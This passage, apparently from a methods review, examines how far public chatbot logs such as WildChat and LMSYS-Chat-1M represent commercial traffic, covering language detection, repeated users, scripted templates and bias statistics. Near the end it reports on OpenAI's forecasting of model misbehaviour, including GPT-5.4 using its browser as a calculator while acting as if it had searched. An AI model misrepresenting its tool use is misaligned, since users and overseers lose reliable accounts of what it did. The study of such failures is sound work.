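Ma and colleagues also report that 11.3% of the Australian conversations were in Persian and 3.1% in Yoruba, a West African language, compared with 5.7% in Chinese. Far more people in Australia speak Chinese than Persian. Some of the Persian conversations may come from people in Iran, another country OpenAI doesn't serve, using VPNs with Australian addresses. A few heavy users could also account for the high share. The Yoruba figure is at least as likely to come from errors by the language detector.

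A language detector typically compares the letters and letter sequences in a text with those of each language it covers, then picks the best match. A message such as "ok" gives it almost nothing to compare, so the result may be close to a guess. Mislabeled messages hardly affect the share of English, but they can outnumber the real messages in a rare language. Suppose a log has a million English turns and 500 Yoruba ones. If the detector mistakes one English turn in a thousand for Yoruba, it will add 1,000 false cases to the 500 real ones.

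This may be one reason language counts vary so much. Zheng and colleagues found 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues found 65 in the same dataset. The two teams used different language detectors, and Zhao and colleagues excluded languages with 100 or fewer prompts, at least in their count for WildChat.

Messages that mix languages cause a different problem, because the detector assigns only one language to each turn. Zhao and colleagues found that WildChat users often switched between languages. One user asked in Chinese how to write the "introduction" of a paper, using the English word. Another asked in Chinese for a dialogue in English. A detector would probably label both messages Chinese, so the label would not show that the second user needed a reply in good English.

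Pasted text can have the opposite effect. If someone in Brazil pastes in a long English contract and asks in one line of Portuguese what it means, the detector will probably label the message English, though the user wants an answer in Portuguese.

Romanised text, which uses the Latin alphabet for a language usually written in another script, is even harder to identify. A Hindi speaker might type "mujhe job application likh do", meaning "write me a job application". A detector trained on Hindi only in Devanagari, its usual script, can't recognise this as Hindi. It will label the text as a language that uses Latin letters, and may select English because of the words "job application". The same can happen with Persian, Arabic or Urdu typed in Latin letters.

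These errors affect some users more than others. A search for Hindi in a log will find the messages in Devanagari but miss the romanised ones, which are probably more casual and more often typed on a phone. The missed messages may also be counted as English, which would overstate how much English the users write.

Donated histories still have some of this problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that their analysis works mainly on English text and probably under-represents switching between languages. At first, 5% to 9% of conversations in each country didn't fit their topics, and the ones they left out were typically very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code.

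WildChat's records include the languages each visitor's browser was set to accept, which allows a partial check of its language labels. A researcher could select messages labelled English from browsers set to Hindi and have a Hindi speaker look for romanised Hindi among them. This would miss everyone who types romanised Hindi but leaves their browser in English.

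## Heavy users, scripts and repeated prompts

WildChat's first release has about five conversations per IP address. People who return to a chatbot tend to ask for similar things in similar words, so a returning user's fifth conversation shows less about visitors in general than a new user's first. A million conversations therefore carry less information than a million independent observations. Scripts make the problem worse because one person can use them to send thousands of near-identical prompts.

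### Repeated users and the margin of error

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. In a chat log, each user's conversations form one. The design effect is the variance of an estimate from clustered data divided by the variance it would have if the same number of observations were independent. If every user has $m$ conversations, it is

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one user's conversations are on the variable being studied. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different users and 1 if they are identical on that variable. With 20 conversations per user and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 100,000 conversations give about as much information as 15,000 independent ones.

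The same log can have a different $\rho$ for each research question. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 conversations. People settled on a way of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations, then used it for a much wider range of tasks. An estimate of how politely people write to chatbots would therefore probably have a larger design effect than an estimate of what they ask about.

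A few heavy users can raise the design effect sharply. When users have different numbers of conversations, $m$ in the formula becomes $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number from user $i$. Suppose 900 people have one conversation each and one person has 100, all about the same story. The average is 1.1 conversations per user, but the adjusted $m$ is 10.9. If $\rho$ is 1, the 1,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 92.

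*RAW* estimates how a refusal changes the chance that a user sends another message. One of its samples has 29,936 WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 from 10,130 hashed IP addresses. When the conversations were treated as independent, the estimated effect was an increase of 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 10.3. Allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times larger and widened the interval to between −5.9 and 22.2, so the data no longer showed a clear effect.

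Variance is the square of the standard error, so the design effect was $6.55^2$, or about 43. For this estimate, the 29,936 conversations in the sample therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Users in the sample averaged three conversations. If every user had exactly three, the formula could not give a design effect above 3. A small number of heavy users must therefore account for much of the increase, though the large weights that the statistical adjustment gives to some conversations may also have contributed.

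The factor of 6.55 applies only to that estimate, not to WildChat as a whole. The same calculation gives very different results for other models. The figures in the last column below, except the one for GPT-3.5, are approximations calculated from the widths of the published confidence intervals.

| Model (WildChat, risky prompts) | Conversations | IP addresses | From addresses with more than one | Growth in standard error |
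|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29,936 | 10,130 | 76% | 6.55 times |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 36,410 | 4,483 | 93% | 5.3 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21,400 | 3,929 | 88% | 2.7 times |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20,690 | 1,017 | 96% | 1.3 times |
| GPT-4o | 14,966 | 10,399 | 34% | 1.2 times |

GPT-4.1 mini has the most repetition but almost the smallest increase, so a researcher can't guess the design effect from the number of conversations per address and has to calculate it for each estimate.

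Even a design effect of 43 adds little error when estimating a share of a whole log. In the earlier example of a log that is 25% coding, it would raise the margin of error for a million conversations from under 0.1 percentage points to about 0.6, still far below the 15-point selection bias. Clustering matters more for small subsets, such as WildChat-4.8M's conversations from Vietnam, most of which came from a few hundred people.

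Clustering also affects how researchers test models. If one person's requests for the same story appear in both the training data and the test data, a model can do well on the test because it has already seen near-copies. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate chatbot users. To avoid this problem, they kept all of each WildChat user's conversations together in the training, validation or test set.

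### Hashed addresses as a stand-in for users

All of these calculations treat a hashed IP address as a person, though people change and share addresses. Counting one heavy user with 50 addresses as 50 people makes the conversations look more independent than they are. Counting 50 students who share a university address as one person has the opposite effect.

To remove shared networks from WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every address associated with more than three countries, states or languages. They also dropped addresses with more than 161 conversations, the highest count shared by at least ten addresses. Together these rules removed 3,099 addresses (0.2%) and 677,000 conversations (21%). The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each.

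The filter can't distinguish a university from one person who uses the chatbot every day, or from a script running on one server. It would also drop a language learner who practises four languages. It does show how concentrated the log is, since about one address in 600 supplied a fifth of the conversations.

### Templates in WildChat-4.8M

Hicke and Tomlinson count a conversation as templated if it is one of at least 100 in the dataset that start with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The ten most common make up over 15%.

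The most common template, used in 200,698 conversations (6.3% of the dataset), describes the model as an AI named Zexy in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. The second, used in 145,547 (4.6%), is a request for prompts to paste into the image generator Midjourney. Others in the top ten are for screening job advertisements, translating recipes into French and identifying named entities in financial texts. Many of these look like prompts from software that was using a free research service.

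Nine of the ten prompts appear mainly in sharp spikes after September 2024. The exception is the Midjourney template, which many people may have copied from a common source. During the spikes, a smaller share of conversations came from addresses that had been active before. Scripts that keep changing their IP address are a more likely explanation than a crowd of new visitors, who wouldn't all type the same 500 characters. If so, grouping conversations by address fails for automated traffic, where it is needed most, because each request looks like it comes from a new person.

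Many visitors also seem to have used the service as a substitute for the API. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), many WildChat-4.8M conversations have an earlier exchange or worked examples pasted into the first message, apparently to get around the service's restrictions. The Zexy template begins with speaker labels like those in a pasted exchange. If its script sent the recent chat again each time someone in the group posted, a chat of 50 posts would appear in the log as 50 one-round conversations with long opening messages. This would help explain why the average WildChat conversation became shorter while the average user message became much longer.

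The Zexy script might also have contributed to the sudden rise in self-expression among WildChat's Australian conversations in 2025, since that category includes chitchat and role play. Anyone with the dataset could check this by searching those conversations for the template's opening words.

The true share of automated use is probably higher than 39%. Removing the templated conversations shrank the spikes by more than half, but Hicke and Tomlinson still found unusually many conversations and addresses. Their definition of templated conversations misses any script that puts the changing text first, such as one that pastes in an article and then asks for a summary.

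### Repeated prompts on the LMSYS site

LMSYS-Chat-1M has the same problem, but it is harder for outsiders to measure. Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had submitted many of the prompts in two of their 20 topic clusters, and they left deduplication for future work.

The release has no user identifiers or timestamps to test that suspicion. If 500 prompts are nearly identical, a researcher can't tell whether they came from one address in ten minutes or from 500 people over five months. The second case is quite possible on a site where people compare models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports high rates of repeated and near-identical prompts in arena data, both within a month and across months. A script could produce this pattern, but so could many visitors trying the same well-known riddle on each new model.

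To compensate for missing user identifiers, *RAW* treats groups of near-identical prompts as clusters. This hardly changed the confidence intervals on the LMSYS data, but that is only weak evidence that repeat users don't matter there, because the method can't link different questions from the same person. In the WildChat GPT-3.5 sample, where conversations can also be grouped by IP address, the interval widened by a factor of about 3.7 when grouped by prompt and 6.55 when grouped by address.

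### Noise or demand

Whether a researcher should remove scripted conversations depends on what traffic the dataset is meant to represent. If it is meant to represent a consumer chat app, where people mostly type their own messages, the Zexy conversations are overcoverage. Microsoft evidently takes a similar view of Copilot, since likely bot content had already been removed from Hicke and Tomlinson's data.

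A log meant to represent a company's API traffic should include scripted requests, because customers' software sends them. The same kinds of task also recur often. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the ten most common tasks made up 32% of its business customers' API traffic, compared with 24% of use on Claude.ai. Deleting every repeated prompt from such a log would remove much of the API's ordinary use.

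Anthropic also publishes figures for "automation", meaning exchanges in which the user hands over a task instead of working on it with Claude. People also do this when typing prompts themselves, so the figures don't measure scripted use. In September 2025, Anthropic put automation at 77% of business use of its API and about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The API figure later fell sharply, although all API traffic still came from software. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified.

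Even with the scripts kept, WildChat is not a sample of API traffic, because its scripts belong to people who wanted a free model and didn't mind publishing their data. A bank that pays for an API and sends it customer records would have avoided the site. The job-advertisement template is evidence that someone automates that task, but its 24,949 conversations are weak evidence of how common the task is among paying customers.

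Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI filtered customer prompts for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It used prompts entered in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and excluded data from customers using the API in production. It also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 per user. Later researchers have used similar rules to clean public logs.

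### What three cleaning rules throw away

The effect of dropping templates depends heavily on how a researcher defines a template. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) removed any conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times across the log. The table compares this rule with others.

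| Rule | Conversations it was applied to | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates (Suh and colleagues) | WildChat-4.8M | 10% |
| Near-duplicates (Naous and colleagues) | English, first release | 20% |
| Repeated seven-word run (Suh and colleagues) | English, first release | 36% |
| Same first 500 characters (Hicke and Tomlinson) | WildChat-4.8M | 39% |
| Repeated seven-word run (Suh and colleagues) | English, new in WildChat-4.8M | 76% |

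The increase from 36% to 76% under the same rule is further evidence that automated use grew after the first release. But the rule also removes ordinary requests. "Write me a cover letter for a" is seven words long, and if it appears more than 100 times, the rule removes every message that contains it. The rule also removes long messages more often than short ones, because a long message is more likely to contain a common phrase.

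A less drastic option is to keep one conversation from each group. *MemBubble* (2026) does this for LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, grouping conversations whose opening messages share their first 200 characters and keeping the one with the most messages in each group. The Midjourney template then counts once, however many people used it. Keeping the longest conversation also makes the remaining conversations longer than is typical.

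Another approach is to look for repetition within each user's history, which avoids flagging people who each used a popular prompt once. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) checks whether the same 120 characters recur in messages from one address. In the English part of WildChat's first release, this marked 5,777 addresses as scripted and left 92,557. The check could also mark a programmer who pastes the same function into eight messages while debugging, and it would miss scripts that change address.

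Capping the number of conversations per user limits the influence of heavy users without removing them. In the example of 900 people with one conversation each and one person with 100, keeping only ten from the heavy user makes the estimate much more precise. The remaining 910 conversations are equivalent to about 830 independent ones, up from 92 without the cap.

However, the cap also changes what the estimate measures. The heavy user's story made up 10% of conversations before the cap and makes up 1.1% after it. If the goal is to describe conversations on an assistant, and such users really do account for a tenth of them, the cap introduces an error. Copilot's power users use it for different kinds of tasks than its occasional users do, so a cap would change the mix of tasks there too. A researcher who only wants a valid margin of error can keep every conversation and calculate the standard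 error by user, as *RAW* does.

A cap also depends on recognising users. It would stop a script that runs from one address, but not one that changes address with every request. Targeted rules can remove a known heavy user, but they may also remove unrelated conversations. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* removes one prolific WildChat user by dropping conversations that mention characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. The characters include Monika and Yuri, so the rule could also drop a request for help with an email to a colleague named Monika.

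Hicke and Tomlinson used only WildChat-4.8M conversations from before September 2024 in their main analysis. This avoids most of the spikes without requiring a decision about each prompt, and it keeps ordinary repeated requests. Some templates remain, including the Midjourney one, but removing them did not significantly change the measured trends.

Dropping the last 11 months removes real visitors' conversations along with the scripts. It removes every conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, which came out in April 2025. It also makes the log a worse match for current traffic. Writing and technical help made up a shrinking share of ChatGPT use between September 2024 and July 2025, and a log that ends before that period can't show whether WildChat's visitors were changing in the same way.

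## How far public logs lie from commercial traffic

Few people outside a company can compare a public log directly with the company's private traffic. Two teams, one with access to Microsoft's data and the other to OpenAI's, have compared WildChat with private traffic and reached different conclusions. Hicke and Tomlinson compared requests to Bing Copilot with those in WildChat and concluded that WildChat doesn't represent typical use. OpenAI's researchers used WildChat to predict how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and found it a weak but useful substitute for private data. Neither team tested LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareGPT.

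### Bing Copilot and WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson started with all conversations held through Bing Copilot's English-language interface between January and September 2024. They excluded everyone who had used it in the first three months, so most of the remaining users were probably new. They then drew two samples: one of about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September, which tracks overall traffic, and one of every conversation from 11,905 users.

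Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have included very few heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson instead picked about 250 people who had been active on one day, about 250 who had been active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more. They compared occasional users (active on 1 to 10 days), a middle group (11 to 25 days) and power users (26 or more).

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled every conversation with one of 30 domains, such as travel or programming, and one of nine intents, such as looking up a fact or generating text. Hicke and Tomlinson ran the same classifier on WildChat-4.8M's conversations from before September 2024. They averaged each person's conversations before averaging across people, so each person counts equally in the shares below.

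| Domain | Copilot, occasional users | Copilot, power users | WildChat, occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and auto | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Law and politics | 3.4% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

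About 32% of the activity by WildChat's occasional users would have to move to a different one of the 30 domains to match the mix among Copilot's occasional users. Creative writing and programming account for 27.5 of those 32 percentage points. Fourteen domains, including law and politics, education and gaming, have shares that differ by one point or less between the two groups.

Some features of the comparison probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The Copilot group of occasional users contains as many people active on ten days as on one, although one-day users are far more common. WildChat's group is not balanced this way and consists mostly of people who came once. Since programming and creative writing are more common among more active Copilot users, a typical Copilot user may differ more from WildChat users than the table indicates. The open version of WildChat-4.8M also lacks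 its flagged conversations, many of which would have been erotic stories.

Classification errors can shrink a gap too. Suppose the classifier recognises a share $s$ of programming conversations and correctly rejects a share $t$ of all others. If those rates are the same in both datasets,

$$\text{measured gap} = (s + t - 1) \times \text{true gap}.$$

With $s$ at 80% and $t$ at 98%, the measured gap of 9.4 points in programming would correspond to a true gap of about 12. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted their questions from a 2024 study in which GPT-4 agreed moderately to well with human labels, but they used a smaller model and didn't check the domain and intent labels by hand. If the model made different errors on the two datasets, for example because WildChat's users wrote in many languages, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

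### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Hicke and Tomlinson summarise the whole gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of shares lie from their average. Write $p_k$ for the share of category $k$ in one dataset, $q_k$ for its share in the other, and $m_k$ for the mean of the two. Then

$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

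The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when all the shares match and about 0.69 when the datasets have no category in common. If coding makes up 10% of an assistant's traffic and 25% of a public log, the average share is 17.5%. The sum for the assistant is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.175) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.825)$, or about 0.022. The sum for the log is about 0.018, and the divergence is the average of the two, 0.020.

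The study reports values of 0.34 for intents and 0.28 for domains between WildChat and Copilot's occasional users, and 0.26 and 0.19 between WildChat and Copilot's power users. All four appear to be Jensen–Shannon distances, which are square roots of the divergence. The published domain shares for occasional users on both services give a divergence of about 0.085, and its square root is 0.29, close to the reported 0.28. The coding example has a distance of 0.14, so the domain gap for occasional users is about twice as large.

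Hicke and Tomlinson take WildChat's closer match with Copilot's power users as a sign that it over-represents such users. The domain shares only partly support this. Programming has a larger share among Copilot's power users than among its occasional users, and a still larger share in WildChat. WildChat's share of creative writing is more than three times that of the power users. Copilot's power users ask about health more often than its occasional users, but WildChat's users ask about it less often than either group.

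*Bowling with ChatGPT* counts over 2.6 million users in WildChat, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The study compared 300 of these with 300 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, but the donors' use appeared more continuous and in-depth.

The two findings are compatible if WildChat attracted people who used other assistants heavily but visited WildChat only once or twice. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who later became power users of Copilot already asked for different things in their first conversations, so a single visit could reveal a power user's tastes. The 95% also overstates how many people came only once, because some regular visitors' IP addresses changed, which made each of them look like several new users.

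### What the gap costs in sample size

A difference of 9.4 points in programming may not sound disastrous for a free dataset with more than three million conversations. A comparison with a random sample gives a better idea of the damage. Treat Copilot's 5.1% as the truth. A random sample of $n$ conversations, each from a different user, has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$, and here $p(1-p)$ is 0.048. WildChat's squared error is $0.094^2$, or 0.0088. The two are equal when

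$$n = \frac{0.048}{0.0088} \approx 5.5.$$

WildChat is therefore about as accurate as five or six randomly chosen Copilot conversations for estimating how much of Copilot's use is programming. Even this comparison may overstate WildChat's accuracy. A random sample of six has a 73% chance of containing no programming, and the resulting estimate of 0% would be closer to the truth than WildChat's 14.5%. The average squared errors are about equal because small samples are occasionally very wrong.

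The result depends heavily on the subject.

| Domain | Error of WildChat, in points | Random sample with the same expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | +18.1 | about 1 |
| Programming | +9.4 | 5 or 6 |
| Computers and electronics | −6.6 | about 20 |
| Travel | −2.6 | about 46 |
| Health and medicine | −1.8 | about 190 |
| Law and politics | +0.1 | more than 8,000 |

The calculation follows Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, who derived the three-factor formula that Bradley and colleagues later applied to the vaccine surveys. Meng defined the effective sample size of a biased dataset as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. If the dataset contains a fraction $f$ of the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being included and the quantity of interest, the effective size is approximately

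$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, he estimated that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely than others to report their preference, with a correlation of about −0.005. He then imagined a dataset with the same correlation in which 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, had reported whom they would vote for. By his formula, their answers would be only as informative about Trump's share as a random sample of $(1/99) \times 40{,}000$, or about 400, people.

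An analyst who ignored this would also be overconfident. A conventional 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, but in Meng's calculation for an evenly split vote, a correlation of this size puts the estimate about 76 standard errors from the truth. He calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For a given correlation, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the population, so the problem is worse for a population of a billion conversations than for one of a million.

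WildChat isn't a subset of Copilot's traffic, so the correlation has no literal meaning here. Dividing the variance by the squared error still works because it requires only the true share and the estimate.

Meng's effective sample size accounts for selection bias, unlike the one that accounts for repeated users. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for using such data, makes a similar distinction, noting that the usual effective sample size reflects the extra variance from unequal weights but not the selection bias that remains. A million conversations with a design effect of 43 would have an effective size of about 23,000 by the variance calculation, but could still have an effective size of five or six by Meng's.

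### Trends and comparisons

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues from people who ran one of the criticised surveys, disputes the use of Meng's framework to judge whether a survey is fit for its purpose. It estimates that their survey's effective sample size for dividing resources between places is thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. It also argues that the framework leaves out other kinds of survey error and doesn't show whether a survey can track trends, which a biased survey can still do if its bias stays constant.

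The first part of this reply fits WildChat well. The difference between creative writing and law shows that no single effective sample size applies to the whole log. Meng agrees with the principle, writing that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

Hicke and Tomlinson measured intents at the beginning and end of each study period, which makes it possible to test whether WildChat can track trends. Their figures cover the traffic as a whole and are averages over the first ten days and the last ten days.

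| Intent | Copilot, April 2024 | Copilot, September 2024 | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual lookup | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generating or editing text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |

WildChat covers a longer period, from spring 2023 to August 2024, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. The directions agree for factual lookups and text generation but not for gathering information, which grew on Copilot and halved on WildChat. The number of user messages per conversation rose by about half on Copilot and fell slightly on WildChat. A forecast of Copilot's trends based on WildChat would therefore have been right on two of these four measures. A biased dataset can still track trends if its bias stays constant, but WildChat's bias changed as its users changed.

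Scripts don't explain the rise in text generation, since WildChat's trends hold without the templated conversations.

### Replaying WildChat through new models

A log with the wrong mix of topics can still be useful for estimating how a model behaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in ChatGPT.

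OpenAI normally makes these forecasts from recent private conversations. To test how well an outsider could make them, the team also had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations. They then compared the forecasts with the rates they measured in ChatGPT after each model's release.

The error is a ratio, the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of double or half the actual rate scores 2. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. For GPT-5.4, the measured rate of harassment was 63 per 100,000 replies, so an error of 2.44 would mean a forecast of about 26 or 155.

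The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in fewer than 5. The forecasts for these two categories would have to be very wrong to reverse their order. Forecast errors could easily reverse the order of sexual content and harassment, whose rates differ by a factor of only 1.7.

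WildChat was less helpful for choosing between models. Forecasts based on it correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts from private data got the direction of change right in 20 of 27 cases (74%), but they covered only forbidden content, whereas the WildChat figure covers all the tracked categories.

Outsiders face another obstacle, because some kinds of misbehaviour are easier to detect in the model's private reasoning than in its reply. WildChat's average error on these categories was 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

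The private forecasts also had substantial errors, so WildChat's mix of conversations doesn't explain all of the error. For GPT-5.4, the team separated the error caused by using older conversations from the error caused by differences between the test setup and the real product. Most of the largest errors came from the setup. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The private forecast was 1.7 cases of this behavior per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5.

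WildChat forecasts presumably suffer from the same setup flaws. The ratio of 2.44 to 1.75 suggests that replacing recent private conversations with WildChat multiplied the typical error by about 1.4. This estimate is rough because errors from different sources can cancel out. Chance also adds error. If a failure occurs on average five times in 100,000 replies, a replay of that size will often produce three or seven cases, even when everything else is perfect.

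The test also made WildChat look more representative than a comparison with all of OpenAI's traffic would have. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats and people who had opted out of data use. They also dropped conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. WildChat couldn't have included such conversations, because its sites offered only text.

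### Why the two tests disagree

Hicke and Tomlinson found topic shares that were wrong by factors of three to six, while most of the misbehaviour forecasts were within a factor of three. These results can both be right. Write $r_k$ for the chance that a model misbehaves in a conversation of category $k$. The forecast from a log, divided by the true rate, is then

$$\frac{\sum_k q_k\, r_k}{\sum_k p_k\, r_k}.$$

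If a model misbehaves equally often on every subject, the log's mix of subjects doesn't distort the forecast. If it misbehaves only in creative writing, the forecast is off by the same factor as the log's share of creative writing. With the Copilot and WildChat figures, that would make the forecast 6.2 times too high. For a failure that occurs only in conversations about travel, the forecast would be about a fifth of the true rate. Most failures probably lie between these extremes, since a model can insult someone in a story, in a joke or while discussing politics.

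The replay discards each old answer and generates a new one, so the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 hardly matter, except where earlier replies remain in a longer conversation. A researcher who uses WildChat's original answers to estimate how often current assistants fail has to account for both an unrepresentative mix of conversations and answers from outdated models.

The teams also defined success differently. Hicke and Tomlinson asked whether the log resembled ordinary use, and 32% of it would have had to change subject to match. Williams and colleagues asked whether the log was better than having no log, and it was for outsiders trying to find out which failures are common. They still call WildChat a substantially weaker proxy than production data. They add that it may work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models, because it came from people using earlier OpenAI models.

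### The case for calling WildChat representative

According to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, the Washington Post reported in 2024 that researchers regarded WildChat's conversations as "largely representative" of how people use chatbots such as ChatGPT. The passage doesn't name the researchers or give their evidence.

The Post's journalists started with nearly 200,000 English conversations and kept only each user's first prompt of each day, which left nearly 40,000. This rule greatly reduces the influence of heavy users. According to Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, creative writing and role play made up 21% of their random sample of 458 prompts, homework help 18%, searches and other inquiries 17%, work and business 15%, and coding 7%.

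The Post's figure for creative writing nearly matches Hicke and Tomlinson's 21.6%, even though the Post used a different method, so the excess of fiction over Copilot is unlikely to come from a quirk of one classifier or a few obsessive users. The excess of programming is much less certain. The Post's coding figure is only half of Hicke and Tomlinson's 14.5%, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about two points either way. The Post had a separate category for homework, which may have absorbed some programming exercises, and it used only English conversations. Zhao and colleagues also classed only 6.7% of English conversations as coding. If WildChat's true figure were 7%, its gap with Copilot would shrink from 9.4 points to about two, and the equivalent random sample would grow from five or six conversations to more than 130.

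WildChat has conversations in all 30 of Hicke and Tomlinson's domains, and some researchers defend the log on grounds of breadth. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* describes it as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI", which is too strong because the service accepted only text. Covering many uses also doesn't justify treating the log's proportions as estimates of how common each use is in commercial traffic.

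Gupta and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that WildChat isn't representative and use it because it is probably the best public dataset available. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out whether people use chatbots to generate fiction and what kinds they ask for. They could learn this from hundreds of thousands of examples even if fiction's share of WildChat doesn't match its share of any commercial assistant's traffic. Zhao and colleagues, who created WildChat, were also modest. They wrote that the field lacked data on how "a population of users" employs chatbots in practice, which doesn't imply that their visitors represent all users.

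The critics have the stronger case on proportions. Creative writing's share of WildChat is six times its share of Copilot traffic, and travel's share is a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with "largely representative." But Copilot is only one assistant, and an unusual one. Hicke and Tomlinson's results show that WildChat is a poor guide to Copilot. The Post's researchers had ChatGPT in mind, and it would take a similar comparison with ChatGPT to show how poor a guide WildChat is to that assistant.

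### Who, when and which product

Differences in dates explain little of the gap in factual lookups. Lookups made up 49.2% of Copilot's traffic at the end of September 2024 and 16.6% of WildChat's about a month earlier, a gap of nearly 33 points.

Dates matter much more to someone who uses the log now. Rijo reported that writing's share of ChatGPT use fell from 34% to 21% in the 26 months after July 2024. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. They suspect that the newest conversations would best forecast these rates. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in user traffic may not explain all of the variation.

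The effect of when a log was collected is hard to separate from the effect of who was using the chatbot. On Copilot, traffic as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users did, and the differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as the changes in individual users. Most of the shift came from new users with different habits. A log from 2024 is therefore out of date partly because it lacks the people who started using chatbots afterwards.

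Comparing users by activity level partly shows how much the gap between WildChat and Copilot depends on who the users are. About 15% of use differs in subject between Copilot's occasional users and its power users. Comparing WildChat's occasional users with Copilot's power users reduces the mismatch in domains from 32% to about 25%. If WildChat's visitors were power users of other assistants, that would account for roughly a quarter of the gap. The rest could come from any other difference between the groups, including country, language and the wish to stay anonymous.

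The product probably explains much of the remaining difference. Bing Copilot is attached to a search engine, and some people used it as one. In April 2024, 5.3% of its conversations were attempts to reach a particular website, such as typing "facebook", which WildChat's visitors almost never did. With creative writing and programming removed from both datasets, about 19% of WildChat's remaining use would still have to change subject to match Bing Copilot's. Computers and electronics, home and auto, and travel make up almost two thirds of what WildChat lacks. People have long typed questions about broken printers or cheap flights into search engines, so a comparison with ChatGPT might show a smaller shortage of these subjects.

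Ma and colleagues found a similar excess of requests to produce something when they compared WildChat's Australian users with ChatGPT's users worldwide, so the excess is less likely to be specific to the comparison with Copilot. The difference in writing was only five points, though, and OpenAI's writing category includes editing and translation as well as stories, so the comparison doesn't show how much more fiction WildChat has than ChatGPT.

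WildChat's share of health conversations is probably further from that of today's ChatGPT than from that of Copilot in 2024. It was below Copilot's share, and Rutgers University put health at about a tenth of its panel's ChatGPT conversations. The Rutgers classifier and panel differ from Hicke and Tomlinson's, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but health makes up a larger share of conversations in both commercial products than in WildChat.

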